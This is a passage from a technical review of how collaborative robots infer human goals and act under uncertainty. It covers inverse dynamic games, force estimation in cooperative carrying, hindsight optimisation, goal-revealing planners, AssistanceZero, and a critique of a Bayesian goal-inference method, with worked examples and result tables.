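More observations don't correct for friction that the model leaves out. Suppose the human now wants the right-hand end and pushes +0.5, the robot pushes +1, and friction takes away 0.6. The ball moves by 0.9 instead of 1.5. The robot subtracts its own push and gets −0.1, which is closer to a human push of −0.5 than to one of +0.5. With bumps of 0.5, its belief that the human wants the right-hand end falls to 0.54 after this step and to 0.48 after a second one like it, although the human pushed right both times.

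Friction opposes the ball's movement, which the robot's push usually determines, so the robot mistakes friction for human resistance. When its belief that the human wants right drops below a half, the robot starts pushing left. The human's and robot's pushes now differ by too little to overcome friction, so the ball stays still. The robot interprets this as strong resistance from a human who wants right, its belief rises back to 0.78, and it pushes right again.

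A force sensor in the robot's grip can help by measuring how hard the object pushes or pulls on the robot. The robot then has less need to infer the force from movement, but the reading still includes the effects of the object's weight and inertia.

### Inverse dynamic games

In the rail example, the robot knew in advance how a person with each goal would push. Control engineers often assume less prior knowledge and model the partners as players in a dynamic game. The players act on a shared state, and each tries to minimise a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Unlike in an assistance game, the players' cost functions can differ. An inverse dynamic game is the problem of recovering each player's cost function from the trajectories they produced together.

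Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as the ball's distance from a point and the effort of pushing, so that only the weights are unknown. Even then the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. They therefore choose the probability distribution over trajectories that assumes the least beyond the observed averages of these features:

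$$p(\zeta) \propto e^{-\sum_i J_i(\zeta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a trajectory, including everyone's actions, and $J_i$ is its cost to player $i$. This has the same form as the noisily rational model, but it applies to whole trajectories and to the players' total cost.

The method also requires knowing whether the players minimised their total cost together or are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing policy alone. If they cooperated, Inga and colleagues can guarantee only that the estimate reproduces the right total cost, which is not enough for a robot to infer what its partner cares about.

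Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations and Incomplete Trajectories*, construct a case where two different pairs of cost functions produce exactly the same state trajectories. Two players push one object along a line, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u^1_t + u^2_t$, and both want it near zero. At each of the two moves their costs are

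$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q^1 x^2 + (u^1)^2\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q^2 x^2 + 2(u^2)^2\right)$$

The weights $Q^1$ and $Q^2$ set how heavily each player penalizes the object's distance from zero, and player 2 penalizes effort twice as heavily as player 1 does. From any given starting point, the object follows the same path whether the weights are (1, 1) or (½, 2). If it is at 10 before the last move, it ends at 4 in both cases. With weights (1, 1), player 1 pushes it 4 units and player 2 pushes it 2, and with weights (½, 2) these amounts are reversed.

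Unlike a camera pointed at the object, a robot that is one of the players has a record of how hard it pushed, so it can tell these cases apart. Without that record, even a little noise would make the ambiguity much worse, because other weights nearly fit too. Starting from 10, the weights halfway between the two pairs, (0.75, 1.5), put the object at 3.42 after the first move instead of 3.40.

Even a full record of a person's actions leaves some ambiguity. Multiplying all of the person's costs by ten doesn't change their best policy, so the robot can infer the costs from behaviour only up to a constant factor.

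Li and colleagues also built a solver for imperfect data. In simulations of two cars, it inferred the drivers' costs from noisy positions and headings, without speeds and with nine of the 40 time steps missing. It predicted the cars' paths from new starting points better than a method that assumed drivers plan everything at the start and never react. But each car had its own position in the state, so the data showed which driver had moved which car, which the single position of a shared ball would not show by itself.

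### Noisy players

People don't push with exactly the same force each time, and most earlier methods for inverse games either ignored this or assumed that the amount of noise was known. Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Linear–Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, recover the cost functions of all the players, up to a constant factor, together with the size of the noise. Their method has three steps:

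1. From repeated runs, it estimates each player's policy by fitting a straight-line relation between the state and that player's actions.
2. It finds the cost weights for which these policies form a Nash equilibrium. In this model the noise doesn't change the best policies, so the method can ignore it here.
3. It subtracts the movement that the known dynamics and the recorded actions explain, and estimates the noise from what remains.

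The last step is like the robot on the rail subtracting its own push, but this method subtracts the human's actions too. It therefore needs the exact dynamics and a record of both agents' actions, and a camera on the ball provides neither.

Günther and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two players and 20 runs, and repeated the test ten times. The table gives the largest errors as a percentage of the largest true value, averaged over the ten repetitions.

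| Time steps used | Error in the average path | Error in the average actions | Error in the variance of the paths | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19% | 6.0% | 11% | 1.4 s |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.2 s |
| 500 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 1.7% | 16.8 s |

With 20 time steps, the estimated costs reproduced the path about thirty times more accurately than they reproduced the actions. A close match to the shared object's path is therefore weak evidence that the robot has correctly inferred what each partner was doing.

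In this model, the noise is the same however hard anyone pushes. A follow-up paper, *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026), lets the noise depend on the state and the players' actions, so a harder push can be less precise. Such noise changes the best policies, because a player may push more gently to stay accurate. The new method describes the complete set of cost functions that fit the data, rather than a single one.

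Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, do the same for systems with built-in constraints, such as two hands that a rigid board keeps a fixed distance apart. They find that such constraints can make the costs harder to identify. They also show that the set of costs that fit is convex, so any mixture of two answers in the set also fits. This result assumes that all the players' policies are known. In Li and colleagues' example, where only the states are known, the halfway mixture doesn't fit exactly.

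All these methods, at least when they model a Nash equilibrium, assume that the players have already adapted to one another. Tao and colleagues' participants were new to the task, so there is no reason to expect they were in equilibrium with the robot.

### Carrying a load together

Robots that carry objects with people face the same problem, since both partners move the load. Most systems from 2026 estimate how the person wants the load to move next, rather than where they want it to end up. They base this estimate on the robot's joints, a force sensor or the movement of the load.

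Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, built a controller for a four-legged robot with an arm. It treats the partner's intent as the horizontal force and the turning force that the partner applies to the load. The robot has no force sensor, which Cao and colleagues consider expensive, fragile and prone to noise from the robot's own steps. In principle, the robot can work out the partner's force $w$ from its joint angles $q$:

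$$J^\top w = M\ddot{q} + C\dot{q} + G - \tau$$

The terms with $M$, $C$ and $G$ are the torques that the arm's observed motion and weight require, and $\tau$ is the torque from the robot's own motors. The difference must come from the partner, and $J$ converts it from joint torques into a force at the gripper. This is the rail example again, with torques instead of distances.

Using the equation directly would require an accurate model of the arm and its contact with the load. Cao and colleagues instead trained a neural network in simulation, where they applied random pushes of up to 40 newtons along each horizontal direction and knew the true force. The network estimates the force from recent joint positions, joint velocities and arm commands. With 0.08 seconds of history, its average error was 3.0 newtons for a 2 kg load and 8.0 newtons for an 8 kg load. Using only the latest reading raised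 the error for the 2 kg load to 4.4 newtons.

On the real robot, the alignment between the leader's force and the load's movement was between 0.68 and 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This measures how well the robot follows a push, not whether it can tell from the push where the person is going. The robot can't see obstacles, and it walked into them when the leader didn't steer it away.

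When several robots carry the load, each one senses the forces from the human and the other robots as a single combined force, so it cannot tell which part came from the human. In simulation, teams of three or four robots using this method still carried heavy loads better than a single robot did.

Cao and colleagues' robot learns to walk at a speed proportional to the force, so the person has to keep pushing to keep it moving. Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport*, argue that force at one moment does not determine intent. They model a person who pushes in proportion to the difference between the motion they want and the motion they feel, so the person applies no force whether they want a walking robot to carry on or a standing one to stay still. Their humanoid infers the desired motion from about 0.6 seconds of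 joint readings, again without a force sensor.

They compared the methods in simulation, with a virtual human guiding a 5 kg box at 0.7 metres per second.

| Method | Average guiding force | Time to reach 90% of the speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed proportional to force, modelled on PAINT | 30.3 N | 1.73 s | 0.47 m |
| Force from an explicit model of the dynamics | 24.0 N | 1.72 s | 0.45 m |
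| Inferred motion | 3.9 N | 1.20 s | 0.33 m |

These results are averages of five trials per method. The virtual human in the test followed a rule similar to the one used in training, which helps the new method. The trials on the real robot were demonstrations without comparable measurements. The method also depends on people pushing whenever they are dissatisfied, so the robot would interpret a relaxed grip as satisfaction.

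The better the robot follows the human, the less force there is to measure. A force of 3.9 newtons is close to the error of Cao and colleagues' estimates, and some force sensors would miss it. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) had its robot ignore forces below 5 newtons because the sensor was so noisy.

Their robot relies mainly on the movement of the load. They trained a model on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a stretcher-like object. Given the last three seconds of the object's motion and a planned route, the model predicts how a pair of people would move the object over the next second. The robot follows this prediction and adjusts when the force sensor registers a push. The robot does not infer the destination, because it is given the route.

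Six members of the research group, none of whom had used the system before, carried a storage box around corners with the robot. Each of the three controllers had 36 trials.

| Controller | Successful trials | Time | Average force | Physical work at the robot's grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to pushes | 36 | 20.1 s | 13.4 N | 115 J |
| Hand-designed motion planner | 35 | 18.8 s | 9.3 N | 59 J |
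| Learned prediction | 35 | 17.5 s | 8.2 N | 47 J |

The robot that responded only to pushes tended to get stuck in corners, and the user had to manoeuvre it out. Prediction avoided this, but it introduced a feedback loop like the one on the rail. The training data came from two people, but in the trials one of the two carriers was the robot, acting on its own predictions. The model received the object's motion with no record of which part of that motion the robot had caused.

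Yang and Mavrogiannis report that the soft cups of the suction gripper sometimes produced false force readings, which, together with the delay from filtering, could make the robot oscillate. This moved the box, and because the predictive controllers took the box's motion as input, their response may have reinforced the oscillation. The hand-designed planner and the learned model each failed once, when the gripper lost hold of a box that had been oscillating.

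## Choosing actions while the goal is uncertain

A robot can often help before it knows the human's goal, because different goals may call for the same action at first. Many systems, however, help only with the most likely goal, often after its probability has passed a threshold. The system that Fu and colleagues built in 2026 tracks several goals but assists with only the most likely one.

The robot can instead choose the action with the highest expected value over the whole belief:

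$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\, Q(s,a;g)$$

Here $a$ is the robot's action, and $Q(s,a;g)$ is defined as in the noisily rational model, but for the robot instead of the human. The robot weights each action's value under each goal by the probability of that goal, adds these up over the goals, and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a person and a robot are holding an object that belongs on one of two high shelves, A or B. Lifting it saves 2 seconds under either goal. Moving it towards A saves 5 seconds if A is the goal and loses 4 if B is, and the same holds in reverse for moving it towards B. If the robot believes with probability $p$ that A is the goal, moving towards A saves an expected $5p - 4(1-p) = 9p - 4$ seconds. This is more than 2 only when $p$ is above two thirds, so the robot should lift until then. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

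| Belief in A | Helps with the most likely goal | Waits until 90% sure | Picks the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Moves to A, saves 0.95 s | Waits, saves 0 s | Lifts, saves 2 s |
| 0.80 | Moves to A, saves 3.2 s | Waits, saves 0 s | Moves to A, saves 3.2 s |
| 0.95 | Moves to A, saves 4.55 s | Moves to A, saves 4.55 s | Moves to A, saves 4.55 s |

Some systems average the actions rather than their values. The robot in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) computes an action for each goal and averages them, weighted by the goals' probabilities. If the penalty for an action is its squared distance from the best action for the true goal, this average also has the highest expected value. With other penalties, the average can be bad for every goal. For example, if the route to A passes a post on the left and the route to B passes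 it on the right, the average route runs into the post. Tao and colleagues instead use the posterior as the robot's reward.

How much the robot gains from using its whole belief depends on how different the goals are. Farhadi and colleagues study a robot that chooses a level of help between 0 (full human control) and 1 (full robot control). Suppose the best level is 0.8 for grasping a small pill bottle and 0.3 for a large glass, and the loss is the squared distance from the best level. A robot that is 60% sure the goal is the bottle should choose the probability-weighted average, 0.6. Choosing 0.8 instead would increase its expected loss by 0.04. If the robot were 95% sure, the increase would be less than 0.001, and if both objects needed the same level, there would be no increase.

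Farhadi and colleagues derive a loss of the same quadratic form for more general rewards, but their formula compares a robot that uses its whole belief about the goal with one that knows the goal, not with one that guesses it. In their tests, using the whole belief cut completion time by 23% when the goal was very uncertain. Some of this gain may have come from training the inference and the assistance together, since the comparison systems were not trained that way.

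They also argue that a robot should help less when it is less sure of the goal. This makes sense for help directed towards one goal, but not for help like lifting, which is equally useful whatever the goal is.

### The value of learning more

In the expected-value rule, each $Q(s,a;g)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting perfectly for $g$, which the robot could do only if it knew that $g$ was the goal. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after one action, whatever that action is, so the robot has no reason to choose an action that would reveal the goal.

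Suppose the robot from the example has two moves left and considers A and B equally likely. It can start by lifting, which saves 2 seconds, or by pausing, which adds 1 second but lets the person turn the object towards the correct shelf. The robot then has to move to A or B.

| First move | Value according to the rule | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Pause | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

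The rule picks lifting because it is based on the assumption that the robot will know the right shelf by the second move. The robot would still be guessing then, and a guess saves only half a second on average.

This approximation is called *hindsight optimisation*, or QMDP. It is always at least as optimistic as the truth, because a robot that knows the goal can do no worse than one that doesn't:

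$$\sum_g b(g) \max_\pi V^\pi(s;g) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \sum_g b(g)\, V^\pi(s;g)$$

$V^\pi(s;g)$ is the robot's expected total reward from following policy $\pi$ when the goal is $g$. The robot can use a different policy for each goal on the left side, but must use one policy for all goals on the right, though that policy can respond to what the person does.

The approximation does no harm if evidence about the goal arrives whatever the robot does. If the person also turned the object towards the right shelf during the lift, the true value of lifting would be 7. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, argue that this usually happens when someone steers a robot arm, because the person keeps supplying new input. They add that a robot which manoeuvred people into revealing their goals would probably frustrate them. Hindsight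 optimisation is also fast enough to choose an action 50 times a second.

### Helping with several goals at once

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person has a fixed goal and steers as if the robot weren't helping. Far from any target, the cost per step is constant, so the robot moves towards all the goals in proportion to their probabilities. Close to a likely target, the cost falls and the robot helps less, which lets the person make the final adjustments. To make $Q$ quick to calculate, the robot computes it as if the person will stop steering and let it finish the task alone.

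The robot's belief about the goal depends only on the person's joystick commands. Inferring the goal from the arm's path would be simpler, but it would repeat the mistake of the rail robot that ignored its own push.

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimisation and once with a comparison system that predicted a single goal and began to help only when the hand was near an object. People were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joystick less, but they felt less in control. One participant admitted to being faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (preferring the comparison system) to 7 (preferring hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9, although with ten people this preference was not statistically significant.

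People who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who disliked it often steered against the robot, even when it was heading for the correct object. This suggests that the robot had the right goal but not the person's preferred way of reaching it, and a belief over goals alone can't represent that preference.

The second experiment used a harder task, in which participants had to line up a fork in the robot's hand with one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of motion at a time, so they had to keep switching modes to turn the fork. The analysis covered 22 people, who made five attempts with each of four systems: no help, the predict-first system, hindsight optimisation, and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself.

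For 69% of the time, the predict-first system was not confident enough to help. On average it took 29.4 seconds to start helping, while people using hindsight optimisation finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds. By the time the predict-first system started helping, people had usually done the tedious part, turning the fork to point down. Hindsight optimisation could help with this from the start because it was the same for all three bites. It also had a higher success rate than either the predict-first system or no help, and with it eight of the 22 people never needed to switch modes.

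This time people preferred hindsight optimisation to the predict-first system, even though they again felt less in control. They were less keen on full automation, which was the fastest. One person complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. On average people ranked steering without help above full automation, though again the difference was not significant. Hindsight optimisation was also annoying when the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, because the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

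In the third experiment, a person and a robot prepared four gift boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped it. They could not easily work on the same box at once, so the robot had to infer which box the person would choose and pick a different one. If two boxes were likely choices, the robot could start moving towards a third without knowing which of the two the person wanted.

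| Robot's method | Runs with a collision | Robot's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random order | 12 of 26 | 46.4 s | 58.6 s |
| Commits once 50% sure | 8 of 26 | 56.7 s | 60.6 s |
| Hindsight optimisation | 0 of 26 | 64.6 s | 65.9 s |

With hindsight optimisation, the robot could change course whenever the person did, so it avoided collisions but moved more slowly. People waited less than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62), but the whole job took longer. Javdani and colleagues attribute the longer time partly to the better motion planner that the other two methods could use. Ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, not on the method.

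Across the three experiments, using the whole belief helped most when a long, tedious part of the task was the same for every goal. The grasping task had no such part, and people there seem to have cared more about losing control than about the time they saved.

### Steering towards a revealing choice

Evidence doesn't always arrive early enough. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so a robot that only watches will learn little from the first steps. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that tries to bring the informative moment forward. It looks for *critical decision points*, states in which people with different goals would act differently. The basic disagreement score for a state $s$ after a history of actions $h$ is

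$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,h),\; \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,h)\big)$$

The robot has several policies for each goal, because there may be several ways to pursue a goal. Their average, $\bar\pi_g$, gives the probability of each next human action if the goal is $g$. $D$ measures how far apart two of these distributions are. The score is the sum of these distances over every pair of goals, and a state counts as a critical decision point if its score is above a chosen threshold.

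Suppose a ball is on a board with two possible targets, the top right and bottom right corners. When the ball is at the centre, the person tilts right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, whichever corner they want. The two distributions are identical, so $D = 0$. Near the right edge, the person tilts up with probability 0.9 if they want the top corner and 0.1 if they want the bottom one, and otherwise tilts down. If $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, it is now 0.8, and one tilt up or down raises the robot's belief in that corner from 50% to 90%. The robot can therefore roll the ball to the right, which helps with both targets, and then wait for the person to tilt.

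The cooking version of the robot looks for similar opportunities by planning ahead:

1. It imagines sequences of four alternating actions by the robot and the human. At each point it considers only the five most likely actions, which leaves at most $5^4 = 625$ sequences.
2. It gives each sequence a cost, based on how specific the actions are to a few recipes and how little they would change its belief.
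3. It takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost, observes the human's response, updates its belief and plans again.

For the second part of the cost, the robot uses cosine similarity to compare the belief implied by past actions with the belief implied by the imagined ones. An unchanged belief scores 1, while a change from 50–50 to 90–10 scores about 0.78, so a lower score means a more informative sequence. This part has ten times the weight of the first. The paper's formula for the first part has the wrong sign. Its generality score rises when more policies contain a sequence, but the planner minimises that score, which would penalise the general actions the robot is supposed to prefer.

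General actions, such as fetching water or a spoon, are unlikely to be mistakes. They also complete the steps that many recipes share, so the human soon has to do something more specific, which helps the robot infer the goal. For example, if the human could be making either salad or stew, the robot finishes gathering the ingredients that both need. The human then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

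The researchers tested the planner in simulation with 30 recipes for oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothies and stew. The human and the robot took turns, and a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither made a mistake. They compared the planner with three others. Bayesian Delegation infers the goal from past actions and picks robot actions that fit the most likely recipe. The second maximises information gain while also rewarding actions that fit the most likely recipe. The third searches for critical decision points without using information about which actions have already happened.

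| Planner | Extra steps per recipe |
|---|---|
| General actions and change in belief | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The new planner usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the recipe and its last wrong guess around the middle. It was therefore unsure of the recipe for a long time, but it made very few mistakes during that period, probably because it chose actions that suited many recipes. The robot predicted the recipe poorly when the researchers removed the preference for these general actions. When they removed the part about belief change instead, it predicted well but took more unnecessary steps.

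The comparison was not entirely even. Bayesian Delegation looked only two actions ahead, and the researchers had to adapt it from a setting where both partners act at once. They also chose the new planner's weights by trial and error. More importantly, the simulated humans never made mistakes or changed their recipe, and the rules did not let them wait. A real cook who isn't ready to commit can stop and let the robot keep working, which would remove much of the robot's ability to force a choice.

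Two trials with a real robot gave similar results. The planner took one extra step to make a kale and tomato smoothie, while the others took seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three extra steps and the others took eight to ten. One of the researchers played the human and described each action aloud, so these trials can't show whether people would get frustrated, which was Javdani and colleagues' concern.

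The same approach works when the human is trying to hide the goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot lets the hider see it, so that the hider flees towards a junction. The robot then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In a lab version, where a researcher controlled the hider, the robot needed 27 steps on average to catch the hider. A robot that explored at random needed 39 more steps, and one that only chased the hider needed 24 more.

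### Planning with a learned goal predictor

Hindsight optimisation needs a value for every candidate goal, and the cooking planner needs policies for every recipe. Neither is practical in Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, which has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house from what has happened so far and uses the predictions to plan. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.

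AlphaZero is given the rules for winning and can calculate the result of any move. AssistanceZero isn't given the human's goal or next action, so its network has to predict both. It predicts the goal by assigning a probability to each of ten block types, including air, at each of the 1,100 positions in the building area. This takes 11,000 numbers, instead of one for every possible house. The network also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.

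The assistant can work out the expected reward of a single action from the network's predictions for single positions. Placing a correct block earns 1 and placing a wrong one loses 1, so if the network gives a block a probability of $p$, placing it has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The assistant can therefore expect an immediate gain from any block it thinks is more than 50% likely to be right. It can start some jobs early, such as digging out the foundations, because most houses need them, but it needs more evidence before adding decorations.

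To plan further ahead, the assistant simulates an action, samples a response from its predictions of the human, adds both to the history and runs the network again. Its prediction of the house can therefore change during the simulation. Unlike hindsight optimisation, this kind of search can value an action for what the assistant would learn from the human's response.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network on games with a simulated human and tested it on houses it had not seen. The assistant cut the simulated human's placements and removals from about 200 to 158. It built 27% of the house itself, and together they finished 80%, more than the human managed alone. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so by then the network had learned to choose good actions without it. In a separate comparison, removing the network's memory of earlier steps raised the human's actions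 from 154 to 192 and left the assistant contributing nothing.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that learned by imitation. They trained this assistant first to predict what a person building a house would do next, and then to copy an expert who had helped people build. A more realistic simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitating assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

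Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then once with each assistant, once with an expert human helper and once alone. The researchers varied the order of the last four builds. The participants didn't know which assistant they were working with.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitating assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
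| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The participants could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house in the game, but the assistants could not. Because each person had an exact target from the start, removing a block was clear evidence that the block didn't belong there. Someone designing a house as they went might remove a block just to see how the wall looked without it. AssistanceZero learned from simulated people who always had a finished plan, so it would probably treat this experiment as a correction and start taking down the rest of the wall.

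## A method for goals that are not on a list

AssistanceZero can work with more possible houses than anyone could list, but each participant had one exact house to build. Tao and colleagues wanted a robot that could help someone with only a general goal, such as keeping the ball somewhere in the lower left of the board. Their method, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in April 2022, has two parts. State-based Multivariate Bayesian Inference estimates the goal from the ball's positions. Evolutionary Value Learning adds up four measurements of how the ball moves, uses the total as a reward function, and keeps retraining the robot's policy as that function changes. *Forming Human-Robot Cooperation for Tasks with General Goal using Evolutionary Value Learning* (Tao, Bowman and colleagues, 2020) gives the equations for both parts.

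### Inferring a goal from positions

Most goal inference starts with a list of candidate goals. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, the robot knows where every task is and assumes that people usually step towards the one they want. Tao and colleagues instead spread probability over the whole board, so any position could be the goal. Their robot uses only the state as evidence, so it doesn't need to see the human's actions.

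They write a state as a list of components, $s_t = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$. On the board there are two, the ball's x and y coordinates. Each component has a hidden value to the human, $f(d_i)$, and $F$ is the list of these values. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid s_t) \propto P(F) \times P(d_1 \mid f(d_1)) \times \cdots \times P(d_n \mid f(d_n))$$

The prior $P(F)$ is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. With two coordinates, it is shaped like a hill, highest at the centre and lower in every direction.

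The likelihood is a product with one factor for each coordinate. If the ball's x coordinate has a likelihood of 0.5 under some $F$ and its y coordinate has a likelihood of 0.2, the position has a likelihood of 0.1. This assumes that once $F$ is fixed, the ball's x coordinate gives no further information about its y coordinate.

Tao and colleagues don't write out the factor $P(d_i \mid f(d_i))$, which should connect what a person wants with where the ball goes. In the noisily rational model, that connection is the assumption that people usually take the better action. Without a stated equivalent here, readers can't calculate the posterior from the equations alone or check whether the assumption behind it is reasonable.

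### A location or a score?

The paper also leaves unclear what $F$ represents. Tao and colleagues describe the result as a probability distribution of the goal's position, which suggests that the unknown is a location. But they define $f(d_i)$ as a value to the human, which suggests a preference score for each location. These two models need different evidence.

If the unknown is a location, the calculation can be very simple. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the standard update for a Gaussian prior and observations that scatter around an unknown centre. Suppose the robot's prior for the target's x coordinate is centred on the middle of the board, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the ball's observed positions scatter around the target by the same amount. After four observations that average 6 cm to the right, the posterior is centred at

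$$\frac{0 + 4 \times 6}{1 + 4} = 4.8 \text{ cm}$$

and its standard deviation has fallen to 4.5 cm. The prior counts as one extra observation at the centre.

The update treats the observations as independent, but a ball is usually close to where it was a moment ago. The physical robot in the experiment took ten samples a second, so after ten seconds the standard deviation in this example would be about 1 cm, even if the ball had not moved.

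If the unknown is a score, the model resembles one from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, whose formulas for the prior and the posterior are almost identical to Tao and colleagues' formulas. Chu and Ghahramani give each item, such as a film, a hidden score, and the evidence consists of comparisons between items. The probability that a person prefers item $v$ to item $u$ is

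$$P(v \succ u \mid f) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(v) - f(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement. With $\sigma = 1$, a person prefers the better of two items about 76% of the time if their scores differ by 1, and 50% of the time if their scores are equal.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues used this model in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) to find comfortable ways of walking in a powered leg exoskeleton. After each trial, users could say whether they preferred it to an earlier one and suggest changes, such as a longer step. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of model.

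The exoskeleton users stated their preferences, but in the board task nobody tells the robot that one position is better than another. The robot would have to assume, for instance, that people prefer the places where the ball stays to the places it leaves. That assumption might be reasonable if the human controlled the ball alone, but the likelihood would still need to include it.

The prior is another problem for this interpretation. Chu and Ghahramani use a *kernel*, a formula that gives similar items similar scores, to compare one item with another. Tao and colleagues' kernel compares the components of a single state, so on the board it compares the ball's x coordinate with its y coordinate. Taken literally, the formula gives no valid prior when the two coordinates are equal, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse. Tao and colleagues may have adapted a model of scores to locations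 without fully changing the notation. Their reward function needs a number for each position on the board, so a location is the more natural interpretation.

### The Laplace approximation

A prior multiplied by a likelihood often produces a curve with no simple formula. Tao and colleagues use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces that curve with a Gaussian. The robot first finds the highest point of the posterior, $\hat F$. It then measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior bends there, and chooses the Gaussian with the same peak and the same bend:

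$$P(F \mid s_t) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat F,\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log P(F \mid s_t)\Big|_{F = \hat F}$$

$H$ is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives. If the bend is sharp, the probability falls quickly on either side of the peak, so the Gaussian is narrow.

For example, suppose an exoskeleton user prefers a new step length to a reference step length with a known score of 0. The new step length's score, $f$, has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probability of this preference is $\Phi(f)$. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The approximation gives 0.51 and 0.81, which is close enough for most purposes. The exact posterior is also skewed slightly to the right, which the approximation can't show because a Gaussian is symmetrical.

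The approximation works well for Chu and Ghahramani's model. They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. It works badly when the posterior has several peaks. If the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to a place near one corner and 0.4 to a place near another, the Gaussian covers only one of the two peaks. The robot would then infer that a person who would be happy with either corner wants only one of them.

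The use of an approximation is also a small clue about the missing likelihood. A Gaussian prior and a Gaussian likelihood for a location give an exactly Gaussian posterior, as in the 4.8 cm example. Tao and colleagues therefore either used a different likelihood or made an approximation they didn't need.

### When a posterior can serve as a reward

Tao and colleagues estimate the probability of each possible goal position, then use this posterior as the main part of the robot's reward. The robot gets a higher reward for keeping the ball where the human's goal is more likely to be. Whether this reward makes sense depends on what counts as success.

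Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a robot that is unsure of the reward function can maximise its expected total reward by using the average:

$$\bar R(s) = \sum_g b(g)\, R(s; g)$$

Suppose a state earns a reward of 1 if it is exactly the target and 0 otherwise. Then every term in the sum is zero except the one where $g = s$, so $\bar R(s) = b(s)$. The expected reward at a state is the probability that it is the target, so the posterior is the correct reward function.

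If a near miss is worth something, this is no longer true. Suppose the ball is on a rail, and the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to a target at 0 cm and 0.4 to a target at 10 cm. The table shows the expected reward for three resting places under four definitions of success.

| Resting place | Exact hit earns 1 | Within 6 cm earns 1 | Minus the distance | Minus the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
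| 0 cm | 0.6 | 0.6 | −4 | −40 |
| 4 cm | 0 | 1 | −4.8 | −24 |
| 10 cm | 0.4 | 0.4 | −6 | −60 |

The first column of rewards comes from the posterior. There, 4 cm is worthless, although it is the best of the three places under two of the other definitions. If being within 6 cm is good enough, stopping the ball at 4 cm guarantees success. Under the plain distance, 0 cm remains the best place, but 10 cm drops from second best to worst.

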